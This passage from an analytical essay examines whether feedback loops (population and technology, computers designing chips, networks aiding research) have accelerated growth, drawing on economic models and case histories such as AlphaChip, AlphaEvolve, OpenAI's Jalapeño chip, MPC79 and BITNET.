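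Because β is this low, hardware has a low threshold for explosive growth in the models, but the historical record shows no self-sustaining acceleration. Companies kept to the two-year schedule by spending more on each generation.

### Disputes about what the figures measure

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure progress in absolute or percentage terms. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips became about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and questions why anyone should be surprised that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. An OECD book describes the same dispute over farming, where constant research can produce constant absolute gains in crop yields even as the percentage growth rate falls. Percentages are more useful for studying feedback loops, because a chip designer benefits from a computer that is twice as fast regardless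 of how many transistors were added to achieve this.

Another objection is that as research on one product gets harder, entrepreneurs can move to a new one that still has plenty of room for improvement. If the number of products grows with the population, each gets a constant amount of research, and the economy can keep growing at a constant rate even though research productivity falls for every individual product. The economist Philip Trammell reports this argument in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* and agrees that the case studies do not rule it out. Bloom and colleagues admit there is a loophole of this kind but consider it unlikely.

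Trammell still thinks that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity. He also found that almost all the models behind the objection have a strange implication. If a fixed number of researchers can keep one product improving exponentially, then concentrating all researchers on fewer and fewer products should produce unlimited output almost at once, which no country or company has ever managed. One way to avoid this implication is to assume that extra researchers on the same product add very little, since even a huge and brilliant team could not double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. Trammell concludes that, under this assumption, full automation would still make the growth rate rise without bound, but perhaps slowly.

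In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue that slow growth doesn't necessarily mean few ideas. They matched US patents to census records of private companies from 1977 to 2021. Like Bloom and colleagues, they found that research spending rose (about threefold) while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research also rose. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 1% tended to obtain 0.26% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it tended to obtain 0.48% more.

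Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back, and suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and the strengthening link between spending and patents is a correlation. Their criticism applies more to the economy-wide β than to the estimate for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip progress directly by counting transistors. If Fort and colleagues are right, a β above 3 overstates how quickly research in general gets harder, and growth models that use such a value underestimate feedback through the wider economy.

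### Population growth as a feedback loop

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, studied a much older loop, in which people invent technology and technology supports more people. It costs the same to invent a plough whether a thousand people or a million use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer also assumed that before modern times, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size:

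p′/p = cp, or p′ = cp².

Here p is population and c is a constant. The equation describes hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. Kremer compared it with estimates of world population going back a million years, a few of which are in the table.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
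| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Over the whole period, each additional billion people was associated with a population growth rate about half a percentage point higher. Under exponential growth, the rate would have stayed constant. The early population figures are very uncertain, but Kremer argues that random errors would hide the pattern more often than create it, and he found similar results with three other sets of estimates.

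Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and therefore larger populations at the start, had faster technological change and population growth, as the model predicts. The comparison covers only a handful of regions, but it is better evidence of a loop than the world total because population size varied between regions over the same period. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the other half of the loop by comparing countries before industrialisation. They found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but not to noticeably higher living standards.

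World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, and Sandberg notes that the hyperbolic curve has not fitted the data since 1970. In 1960, three electrical engineers led by Heinz von Foerster extrapolated such a curve and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking. That date has passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

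Kremer explains the slowdown by rising incomes. Technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so people became richer, and richer people had fewer children. A larger population could still produce more ideas, but those ideas no longer led to further population growth. AI could restore this feedback loop if machines did the research, since a richer economy can build more machines.

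*Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long world output took to double. The first doubling after AD 1 took about 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth in the last half-century has fallen far below the long-run trend.

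This means that nobody can forecast an approaching singularity simply by extending the recent growth of output. But acceleration may not have ended for good. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, observes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation.

### Hanson's three eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) proposes that the economy grew exponentially for long periods and occasionally switched to a much faster rate, rather than accelerating continuously. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years.

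| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The date for industry is late because the transition was slow. Farming competed with hunting for land and workers and replaced it fairly abruptly, whereas industry and farming improved each other. When Hanson wrote, the doubling time was about 15 years, which he modeled as a stage on the way to 6.3 years. Doubling times have since lengthened, so the expected speed-up has not yet appeared.

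Hanson's three-era model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model has an advantage in this comparison because it has about eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. DeLong's series estimates premodern output from population, so for most of history Hanson and Kremer were fitting curves to much the same guesses about how many people were alive. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the hunting and early farming eras pretty poor.

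Hanson calculated that if another switch happened and was as large as earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. He suggested that this might happen within a century. But there have been only two switches between human eras, and if the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996.

In Kremer's model, each additional person slightly speeds up progress, so the feedback loop runs continuously. In Hanson's, growth stays at a fixed rate within each era until the economy is large or dense enough to make a rare change, such as farming, possible. A long record of steady growth is therefore evidence against a continuous loop like Kremer's, but weak evidence against a sudden switch to faster growth.

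In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested several statistics instead of fitting a single curve to history. If computers were about to take over from human workers and set off explosive growth, for example, productivity growth should speed up and a growing share of income should go to the owners of machines and software rather than to workers. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Such tests can detect a change that has already begun to spread through the economy, but they could easily miss one still confined to a few AI laboratories. Nordhaus's data also predate today's AI systems.

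### AI capability, mathematics and productivity in 2026

Recent AI statistics look very different from economic ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many AI benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from 169 and above that trend.

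A jump above the trend by a single model is limited evidence of acceleration, and the index's scale has no natural unit. A steady gain of 14 points a year could reflect steady, exponential or hyperbolic growth in what AI can do for research, depending on how much each point raises the difficulty of the problems AI can solve. The index also does not measure research productivity, because it omits the researchers' time and computing that each gain required.

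The most dramatic series comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results found with AI. This was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

These problems are now being solved at 16 times the previous record rate. This is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because solving a famous problem does not usually help anyone build a better AI model. Even models improving at a constant rate could become able to solve many old problems at once after crossing some threshold of ability. Only 68 problems remain, enough for about 13 months at the recent pace, so the rate must eventually fall however good AI becomes.

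None of this is yet visible in overall productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Both results could be correct, because very rapid progress in mathematics and software adds little to an economy's output when other kinds of work limit it.

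### Why trends do not reveal their causes

Sustaining Moore's law took an 18-fold rise in research. A chart of transistor counts alone leaves this out, so the technology appears to improve by itself at a constant rate. Companies also treated the doubling as a target, so the trend may have been steady partly because managers raised research budgets by as much as the next generation required.

Adding the data on research effort only partly solves the problem. Engineers designed chips with improving computers throughout the period, so the feedback loop was already operating. Bloom and colleagues count what companies paid for research, but not how much more powerful the companies' computers became. Any help from those computers therefore raises measured research productivity, and the β of 0.2 already reflects that help.

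Data on transistors and spending cannot show how much computers contributed to chip research, because two very different histories would produce the same figure. In one, computers contributed nothing, and the underlying β was 0.2. In the other, the underlying β was 0.7, and better computers offset 0.5 of it. Without that feedback loop, each doubling in the second history would have needed about 62% more research than the last, instead of about 15%, and Moore's law would probably have ended long ago.

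Records of major historical events are even easier to read in different ways. According to Sandberg, Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies technological trends, collected a list of evolutionary turning points and concluded that the growth of complexity was about halfway along an S-shaped curve and would slow down. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of turning points was doubling every decade. People remember recent events better and find them more important, which can make change seem to accelerate, and those who already expect a singularity are more likely to look for one.

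Formal statistics do not remove the difficulty. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant, who had written a mathematical paper on the subject, pointed out that any curve can fit the historical data if the analyst does not specify what kinds of error are plausible. They also doubted that sophisticated mathematics gave much more insight than informal argument, because the data are so bad. In a related problem, one of Kremer's main tests found little evidence of a break in population growth around 1970, although later data leave no doubt that it occurred.

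Sandberg thinks that historical trends probably cannot confirm or refute an intelligence explosion, because it would depend on a process that has not yet started. For a loop that already exists, establishing a cause requires comparing groups that have different technology but are otherwise similar. Kremer's isolated regions are the closest to such a comparison in the long-run record, and they concern a loop that operated through human births.

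## Case histories: computers that help to design computer chips

Chip designers have handed work over to computers one job at a time since the 1960s. Case histories include details missing from transistor counts and research budgets, such as which jobs the computers took over and how much time that saved.

### From drawing boards to written descriptions

Intel's 4004 processor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Engineers and draughtsmen drew its layout by hand and cut the pattern into sheets of red film. A camera then reduced the pattern to the size of the chip.

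Wiring was one of the first design jobs that computers took over. In 1961, C. Y. Lee of Bell Laboratories published a method for connecting two points across a crowded surface. A program divides the surface into squares and writes 1 in the free squares next to the starting point, 2 in their free neighbours, and so on until it reaches the target. Counting back down from the target gives the shortest route. A person could do this on squared paper for one wire, but would struggle with thousands of wires that block one another.

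Computers also began to simulate circuits, which engineers had previously tested by building them from separate parts on a board and measuring them. That method worked badly for chips, because components that share a piece of silicon behave differently from separate ones. In 1973, Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced SPICE, a program that turns a circuit into equations, based partly on the rule that the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. SPICE solves the equations for the voltages at one instant, moves forward by a tiny fraction of a second, and solves them again. This let designers find many faults before paying a factory to make the chip.

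Logic gates are small groups of transistors that perform operations such as AND and OR. Until the 1980s, designers chose and connected them largely by hand. Logic synthesis programs, which Synopsys began selling late in that decade, automated this work. An engineer writes what a circuit should do in a precise language, for example "add these two numbers when this signal arrives". The program translates the description into gates that the factory can make, then rearranges them to save space or time. By the late 1980s, university designers were already sending layouts to a shared manufacturing service over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

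Nobody could design a modern chip without such programs. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors. If an engineer could draw one transistor every ten seconds, drawing the 4004 would take less than a working day and drawing Blackwell would take about 290,000 working years, not counting the time to connect and check the transistors. The programs ran on computers built from earlier chips, so the feedback loop was operating decades before designers began to use machine learning.

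### How AlphaChip places the parts of a chip

Human experts kept the job of placing a chip's large components, called macros, for much longer. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that trains and runs AI models, is divided into dozens of blocks. Each block contains macros, which are mostly memory, and a huge number of logic gates. Long wires waste power and slow the chip down, but packing everything tightly leaves no room for the wires. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to arrange 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 squares.

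Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, described a Google system for this job, which the company later named AlphaChip. According to their paper in *Nature*, human designers took months over it, partly because they might wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each attempt. AlphaChip learns by trial and error:

1. It divides the block into a grid and takes in a description of the components and the connections between them.
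2. A neural network gives every permitted square a probability of being the right place for the next macro. The system places that macro and moves on to the next, until it has placed them all.
3. A conventional program then arranges clusters of logic gates around the macros.
4. The system scores the layout by adding the estimated wire length to small penalties for crowded wires and crowded components. A lower total is better.
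5. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that led to good scores more likely, and the process starts again.

The system gets no score until it has finished a layout, so it has to work out which of many placements helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing a very large number of attempts to learn as a result. AlphaChip works faster on a new block if it has already trained on others. After 48 hours of training on up to 20 blocks, it needed no more than six hours to lay out a new one. On a block from an open-source processor, the pre-trained version settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than a version trained from scratch.

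Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that the layouts were better than or comparable to those made by human designers on every important measure. The table gives some of their results for five TPU blocks, and lower numbers are better in every column. A signal is late if it arrives later than the chip's clock allows.

| Block | Power in watts, human / AlphaChip | Latest signal in picoseconds, human / AlphaChip | Total lateness in nanoseconds, human / AlphaChip |
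|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 |
| 2 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 |
| 3 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 |
| 5 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141 |

AlphaChip did better than the human designers on the latest signal in all five blocks, but worse on total lateness in three. Its layouts used about 4% less power overall, with four-fifths of that reduction coming from block 2. These gains in chip quality are modest, so the main benefit would be the months of work saved. The human designers also used commercial design software, so the experiment compared two ways of working with computers.

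### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers soon questioned whether AlphaChip was better than older methods such as simulated annealing, which researchers at IBM published in 1983 and tried out on chip layout. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. It also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one, but it accepts fewer of these as it runs.

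A second group at Google found in 2022 that a well-implemented version of annealing beat the *Nature* method. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined that study with another evaluation and concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also complained that the *Nature* paper had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) published the other evaluation, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. AlphaChip's creators objected that this team had not first trained the system on other blocks, had given it too little computing power, had stopped some training runs too early, and had tested it on older types of chip.

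Google published an addendum to the *Nature* paper in 2024 and released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the system had produced layouts for three further generations of TPU, handling a larger share of each successive one. AlphaChip is trained on blocks from earlier TPUs before it lays out new ones, so each generation provides training material for the next. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply to Markov by AlphaChip's creators, states that the system's lead over human experts had grown with each generation.

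Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with most of these objections in mind. They used Google's pre-trained version, doubled the training time and added designs for a more recent manufacturing process. They also improved their annealing program. Annealing and human experts still did better than AlphaChip and used far less computing power. As of November 2025, Google had not released all the code and data behind the original results.

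This is strong evidence that the published method does not beat the alternatives on public designs. It is weaker evidence about Google's internal version, which was trained on TPU blocks that outsiders can't obtain. Google's engineers have kept using AlphaChip for several generations of an expensive product, so it is probably of some use to them. But only Google's own statements support its claim that AlphaChip outperforms human experts on TPUs.

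Chip design has a feedback loop whichever side is right, because simulated annealing, a method from 1983, is also a computer program. The two sides disagree about whether machine learning makes the loop any stronger than annealing does.

### Gains from AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite computer programs. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system gives the best ones back to the models as starting points. It can therefore work on any problem where a computer can check the answer, including improving much of the software that runs on AI chips and some of the chips' circuits.

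AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI training. This made the kernel, the small program that does the multiplication on the chip, 23% faster on average and cut the total training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel, which runs a central part of most language models, by about 32%.

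AlphaEvolve also improved a circuit for a future TPU by removing unnecessary bits from a unit that does arithmetic. Google's chip designers confirmed that the change was correct. But the logic synthesis software they already used independently found the same unnecessary bits later in the design process, so AlphaEvolve mainly found them earlier.

The loop here is unusually short, because Gemini models helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models. It's also weak if the 1% saving is typical. At one such saving per generation, halving the training time would take 69 generations. But a system like this can find many savings in a single generation, so the 1% is a poor guide to how much it could achieve in total. Google measured all the performance figures on its own equipment.

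### OpenAI's nine-month chip

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it had designed a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom, and that its own AI models had sped up parts of the work. Jalapeño is built for inference, which means running AI models after training. OpenAI said the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a company sends the finished design to the factory. It believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of this kind.

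The chip's development time depends on when one starts counting. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts it at about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. The nine-month figure counts from the first detailed written description of the circuits, according to ServeTheHome's notes on a talk by OpenAI's engineers (*OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). The team already had a concept for the chip in late 2024.

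AI seems to account for only some of the speed. In an interview summarised in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that engineers gave the models components the engineers had already optimised, and the models searched for better settings. He thought human designers could have found all of the improvements themselves. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that some were already on the experts' lists but "would've taken them another month to get to". Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very capable team.

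Reports differ on how much AI improved the chip. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, attributes to OpenAI an improvement of up to about 14% in power, performance and area, the three standard measures of a chip design. OpenAI's announcements do not give that figure. ServeTheHome's live notes, which the site warns may contain errors, list a 56% gain over a human design for one multiplication circuit and a 10% reduction in the area of the matrix multiplication unit. These numbers may well describe different parts of the chip. A gain in one circuit also improves the whole chip by much less, because the chip also contains memory and communication circuits.

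There is much better evidence for the performance of the finished chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems it was compared with. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, although OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair because it used Nvidia's Blackwell chips when the newer Rubin chips were already starting to reach customers. Even a good benchmark score doesn't show how much of the chip's performance is due to AI and how much to the engineers.

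Jalapeño's place in the feedback loop is limited for now. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training, and OpenAI still plans to use chips from Nvidia and others. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its second-generation chip was already deep in development, while the first existed only as engineering samples, so the first can have supplied very little of the computing used to design the second. Chip companies commonly start work on a new chip long before the last one is in use, so a faster chip may not help designers until the generation after next.

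AI may have had a clearer effect on the software. Every new chip needs its own kernels, and writing them can delay the chip's use. OpenAI reports that kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts for selected parts of one AI model. Its team also got three AI models outside the original plan running at high performance within two months.

### Chips designed in weeks

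The start-up Architect Labs says that its AI system designed a chip called Redwood in less than two weeks. Two human architects first wrote a specification. Peddie reports in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the system then produced the detailed circuit description, the tests, and the software needed to run the chip.

No factory has made Redwood yet, but the design runs AI models on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose connections engineers can reprogram to imitate other chips. Buntz (2026) reports in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that the company used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform if Samsung manufactured it. The company estimated that Redwood would run at 1.75 times the speed of a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices and use 47% less power, which would give about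 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy.

The comparison therefore sets a real measurement of Nvidia's product against a forecast for Redwood from the company selling the design. Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The FPGA shows that the logic works, but it does not test the physical layout, which was the hard part of the AlphaChip problem. A manufactured chip can also fail for reasons that an FPGA would not reveal.

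Smaller projects have taken designs further towards manufacture. NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”* describes how researchers made what the university calls the first chip designed through conversations with a language model. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing AI agents on evenings and weekends took a small design to tape-out in five weeks. The project used a shared production run, which puts many customers' designs on the same piece of silicon. It also included mathematical proofs about each layer, from the application down to the circuits. Such proofs for comparable systems had previously taken teams of experts years to produce.

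These chips are far simpler than a TPU, so the times don't apply to advanced products. But they suggest that AI is making chip design possible for people who could never have afforded a team of engineers. If Hanson is right that a large community of toolmakers is important, this could matter more to the feedback loop than saving a month at OpenAI.

### Amdahl's law and the factory

Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, expresses the effect of a bottleneck as a formula. If one part of a job takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

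1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose that a generation of chips takes three years, half of it for design. If design becomes ten times faster (p = 0.5, s = 10), it falls from 18 months to 1.8, but the other 18 months remain. The whole cycle then takes 19.8 months, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even if design took no time, the cycle would still take 18 months.

A similar calculation is possible for Jalapeño, using real dates. The project spans about 30 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the planned start of deployment at the end of 2026, and detailed design took nine of them. If OpenAI halved the typical design time, as Roach reports, that stage would otherwise have taken about 18 months and the whole project about 39. Even if AI accounted for all of that reduction, it would have shortened the full cycle by 23%.

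Manufacturing and testing take up a large part of the remaining time. The US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that a factory needs about 12 weeks to process a typical wafer (the disc of silicon from which chips are cut) and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and final testing take about six more weeks. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and many have to wait for the one before, so more computing power wouldn't allow them all to be done at once.

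The first chips then need thorough testing. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, the steps left between tape-out and large-scale use were checking the silicon, raising the share of chips that work, building complete systems, and maturing the software. OpenAI had engineering samples running in early 2026 and was still qualifying the chip for production in August. If testing reveals a serious fault, the company may have to correct the design and repeat part or all of the manufacturing process. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* cites reports that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell chips could cost more than $10 billion in revenue.

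Larger improvements depend on new manufacturing processes and factories, which take even longer. Jalapeño uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. TSMC started volume production with that process at the end of 2022 and with its next major one about three years later. John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. TSMC broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

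Lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer, has moved more slowly than any of these. The Dutch company ASML delivered its first experimental machines using extreme ultraviolet light in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until 2019. ASML is still the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines and sold 44 of them in 2024.

Computers can speed up some of the preparation for chip manufacturing. Before printing, engineers have to calculate how to distort the pattern so that the light produces the right shape. In 2023, Nvidia said that its GPUs could cut this calculation from two weeks to one night for a single mask, the plate that carries the pattern for one layer. This does not shorten the wafer processing, which takes months.

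Amdahl's law limits how much the design cycle can be shortened, but not how good the resulting chip is. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that designers could not compare many architectures in the past, because evaluating each one took months of human work. If AI can evaluate a hundred in the same time, the next chip may be much better even if it arrives no sooner. Faster design could also make it worthwhile to produce chips for specialised tasks. Both effects would increase loop strength, which the formula leaves out.

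### Why a working loop can still be weak

A case history can show that a feedback loop exists, but measuring its strength requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Jalapeño's case history lacks this comparison because nobody designed the chip again with the same team and budget but without AI.

Design automation took over work that would have needed 290,000 years by hand, yet the research effort behind chips still rose 18-fold. Better tools made more complicated chips possible, and those chips created new work in design, testing and manufacturing. The labour saved is therefore a poor measure of how much the tools accelerated progress, since without them no company would have attempted a chip like Blackwell.

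The choice of cases adds a bias. Companies announce the chips that AI helped them to finish quickly, and have little reason to publicise projects where it wasted time. They also choose which circuits to compare and which human designs to use as the baseline. The industry could therefore produce a few impressive examples whether the average benefit is large or close to zero.

Google could measure AlphaChip's effect on one generation of TPUs much better with a randomized trial. It could assign some TPU blocks at random to engineers who use the system and others to engineers who use annealing and commercial software, then record the hours of work and the quality of the chips. To find the strength of the feedback loop, Google would also have to measure how much the resulting TPUs sped up the design of their successors, which would take several more years.

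## Historical studies of networks and research output

Computer networks let researchers share results, programs and machines over long distances, and some of the resulting work improves the networks themselves. Vinge imagined that a large network might "wake up" as a mind. The historical evidence concerns more ordinary questions, such as whether researchers with network access produce more and how much of their work improves the network.

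### Standards written over the ARPANET

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), connected the first four computers of the ARPANET in late 1969. The machines were of different makes, so their programmers had to agree on how to exchange data. In April 1969 Steve Crocker, a graduate student in Los Angeles, sent the others the first "Request for Comments", a numbered note with proposals and open questions. He soon added rules that favoured speed over polish. A note could be one sentence long, and authors could ask questions without trying to answer them.

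The first notes went out by post, because there was no network yet. Once the ARPANET was working, its users moved the discussion onto it. In 1971 Abhay Bhushan of MIT used one of the notes to propose a standard way to transfer files, and researchers could later fetch the notes themselves as files. Engelbart's laboratory ran the information centre that kept the notes. In 1975 a group of users started a mailing list about how email should work, and in 1977 four of them published a standard format for messages, with lines for the sender, the date and the subject.

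People used email to improve email, which is a direct feedback loop. Comments that would have taken weeks by post could arrive the same day. But larger changes still took years. In 1974, Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the idea behind TCP, which lets separate networks join into an internet. The ARPANET did not switch to it until January 1983, partly because every connected computer needed new software.

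We can't observe how this history would have gone without the network, but we can compare it with a rival project. From the late 1970s, the International Organization for Standardization developed its own set of network standards through national delegations, meetings and formal votes. The ARPANET's standards won. The speed of online discussion may have helped, but they also had military funding and came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system.

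### MPC79: student chips by network

Lynn Conway, a computer architect at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and Carver Mead of Caltech wanted to make chip design simple enough for people who designed whole computers. Each manufacturing process had its own layout rules, often 40 pages or more of minimum widths and gaps. In *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, Conway (2012) recalls replacing these lengths with multiples of one unit, λ (lambda), which depended on how finely the factory could print. The rules then fitted on two pages, and a designer could reuse a layout on a finer process by changing λ.

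Conway tested the method in a course at MIT in 1978. Her students sent 19 designs to PARC over the ARPANET and got packaged chips back about six weeks later. Some of the chips worked, and the failures helped reveal faults in the designs and the method. The next year, she promised any university teaching the course that PARC would return packaged chips within a month if students sent their designs by a fixed date.

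*The MPC Adventures* (Conway, 1982) describes how the MPC79 project worked. PARC sent the universities a schedule, instructions and a library of ready-made circuit parts over the ARPANET. Students drew their circuits on their universities' computers and sent them in a common file format. Software at PARC helped pack 82 projects by 124 designers into 12 composite layouts and converted the layouts for the machine that made the masks. One outside company made the masks and Hewlett-Packard made the wafers. PARC shipped the chips to 12 universities 29 days after the deadline for submitting designs.

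Each project cost a few hundred dollars, whereas a prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months even when things went well. Most of the saving came from putting many designs on the same wafer. Caltech had already done this, and it would also have worked with tapes sent by post. The network mainly helped with coordination. It let a few people in California manage more than a hundred designers and correct the methods while the courses were still running. A teacher who found a fault could tell everyone at once, whereas telephoning would have taken longer with each additional person.

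The students' tools also improved. Clark Baker of MIT wrote a program that worked out which circuit a finished layout would produce, so designers could find wiring mistakes before manufacture. He let others use it over the ARPANET, and it spread quickly. This resembles Burtsev's model, in which shared improvements can make a whole field self-amplifying. Conway thought rivalry helped too, because the universities could see one another's designs and each wanted the latest tools. About 12 universities offered the course in the first year and more than 80 in the second.

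### From MPC79 to MOSIS and the workstation

In 1981 the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute took over the service with DARPA's support and named it MOSIS. According to Good Science Project's *MOSIS the 1980s DARPA Silicon Broker*, MOSIS produced 258 wafers in 1981 and 1,790 in 1985. Researchers typically paid 5% to 10% of the cost of a whole wafer. Turnaround took eight to ten weeks, longer than in MPC79. The staff chose not to shorten it further because waiting for more designs made each one cheaper and let them serve more people.

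Several important products came out of this community. Jim Clark of Stanford made the first version of his Geometry Engine, a graphics chip, in MPC79 and founded Silicon Graphics to develop it. Teams at Berkeley and Stanford designed RISC processors, which use a small set of simple instructions. John Hennessy's Stanford team made its MIPS prototypes through MOSIS, and Sun Microsystems based its SPARC processors on Berkeley's work. DARPA counts RISC among the results of the chip research programme that paid for MOSIS.

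Microprocessors got about 35% faster each year until 1987, when RISC designs were reaching the market. The rate then rose to about 55%, so by 1995 processors were about three times as fast as they would have been under the old trend.

The network deserves only part of the credit for this. IBM had built the first RISC computer in its own laboratory in the 1970s, and Conway reports that a private conversation about IBM's machine partly inspired the Berkeley team. The idea did not depend on the ARPANET, but university researchers needed a cheap way to turn it into working chips, and MOSIS provided one.

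Andreas Bechtolsheim and Forest Baskett of Stanford also made chips in MPC79 before working on the SUN workstation, named for the Stanford University Network. The first SUN used a standard Motorola processor, so MPC79 had given the workstation's designers experience but not its main chip. Engineers soon used workstations to design new chips. Cisco's first routers, which passed data between networks, used a circuit board that Bechtolsheim had designed for the SUN, completing one turn of the network loop about 17 years after the first ARPANET connections.

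### What changed when universities joined BITNET

Case histories like these have no comparison group, but BITNET provides one because universities joined it at different times. The network began in 1981 with a link between Yale and the City University of New York, and offered email, mailing lists and file transfer to researchers in all subjects.

Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, studied papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. They checked whether researchers at each possible pair of 270 US universities wrote more papers together after both universities joined Bitnet, an early academic computer network. According to the 2006 working paper version, the chance of a joint paper in a given year rose by about 40%. It did not rise when only one university had joined, which is consistent with the connection itself causing the increase.

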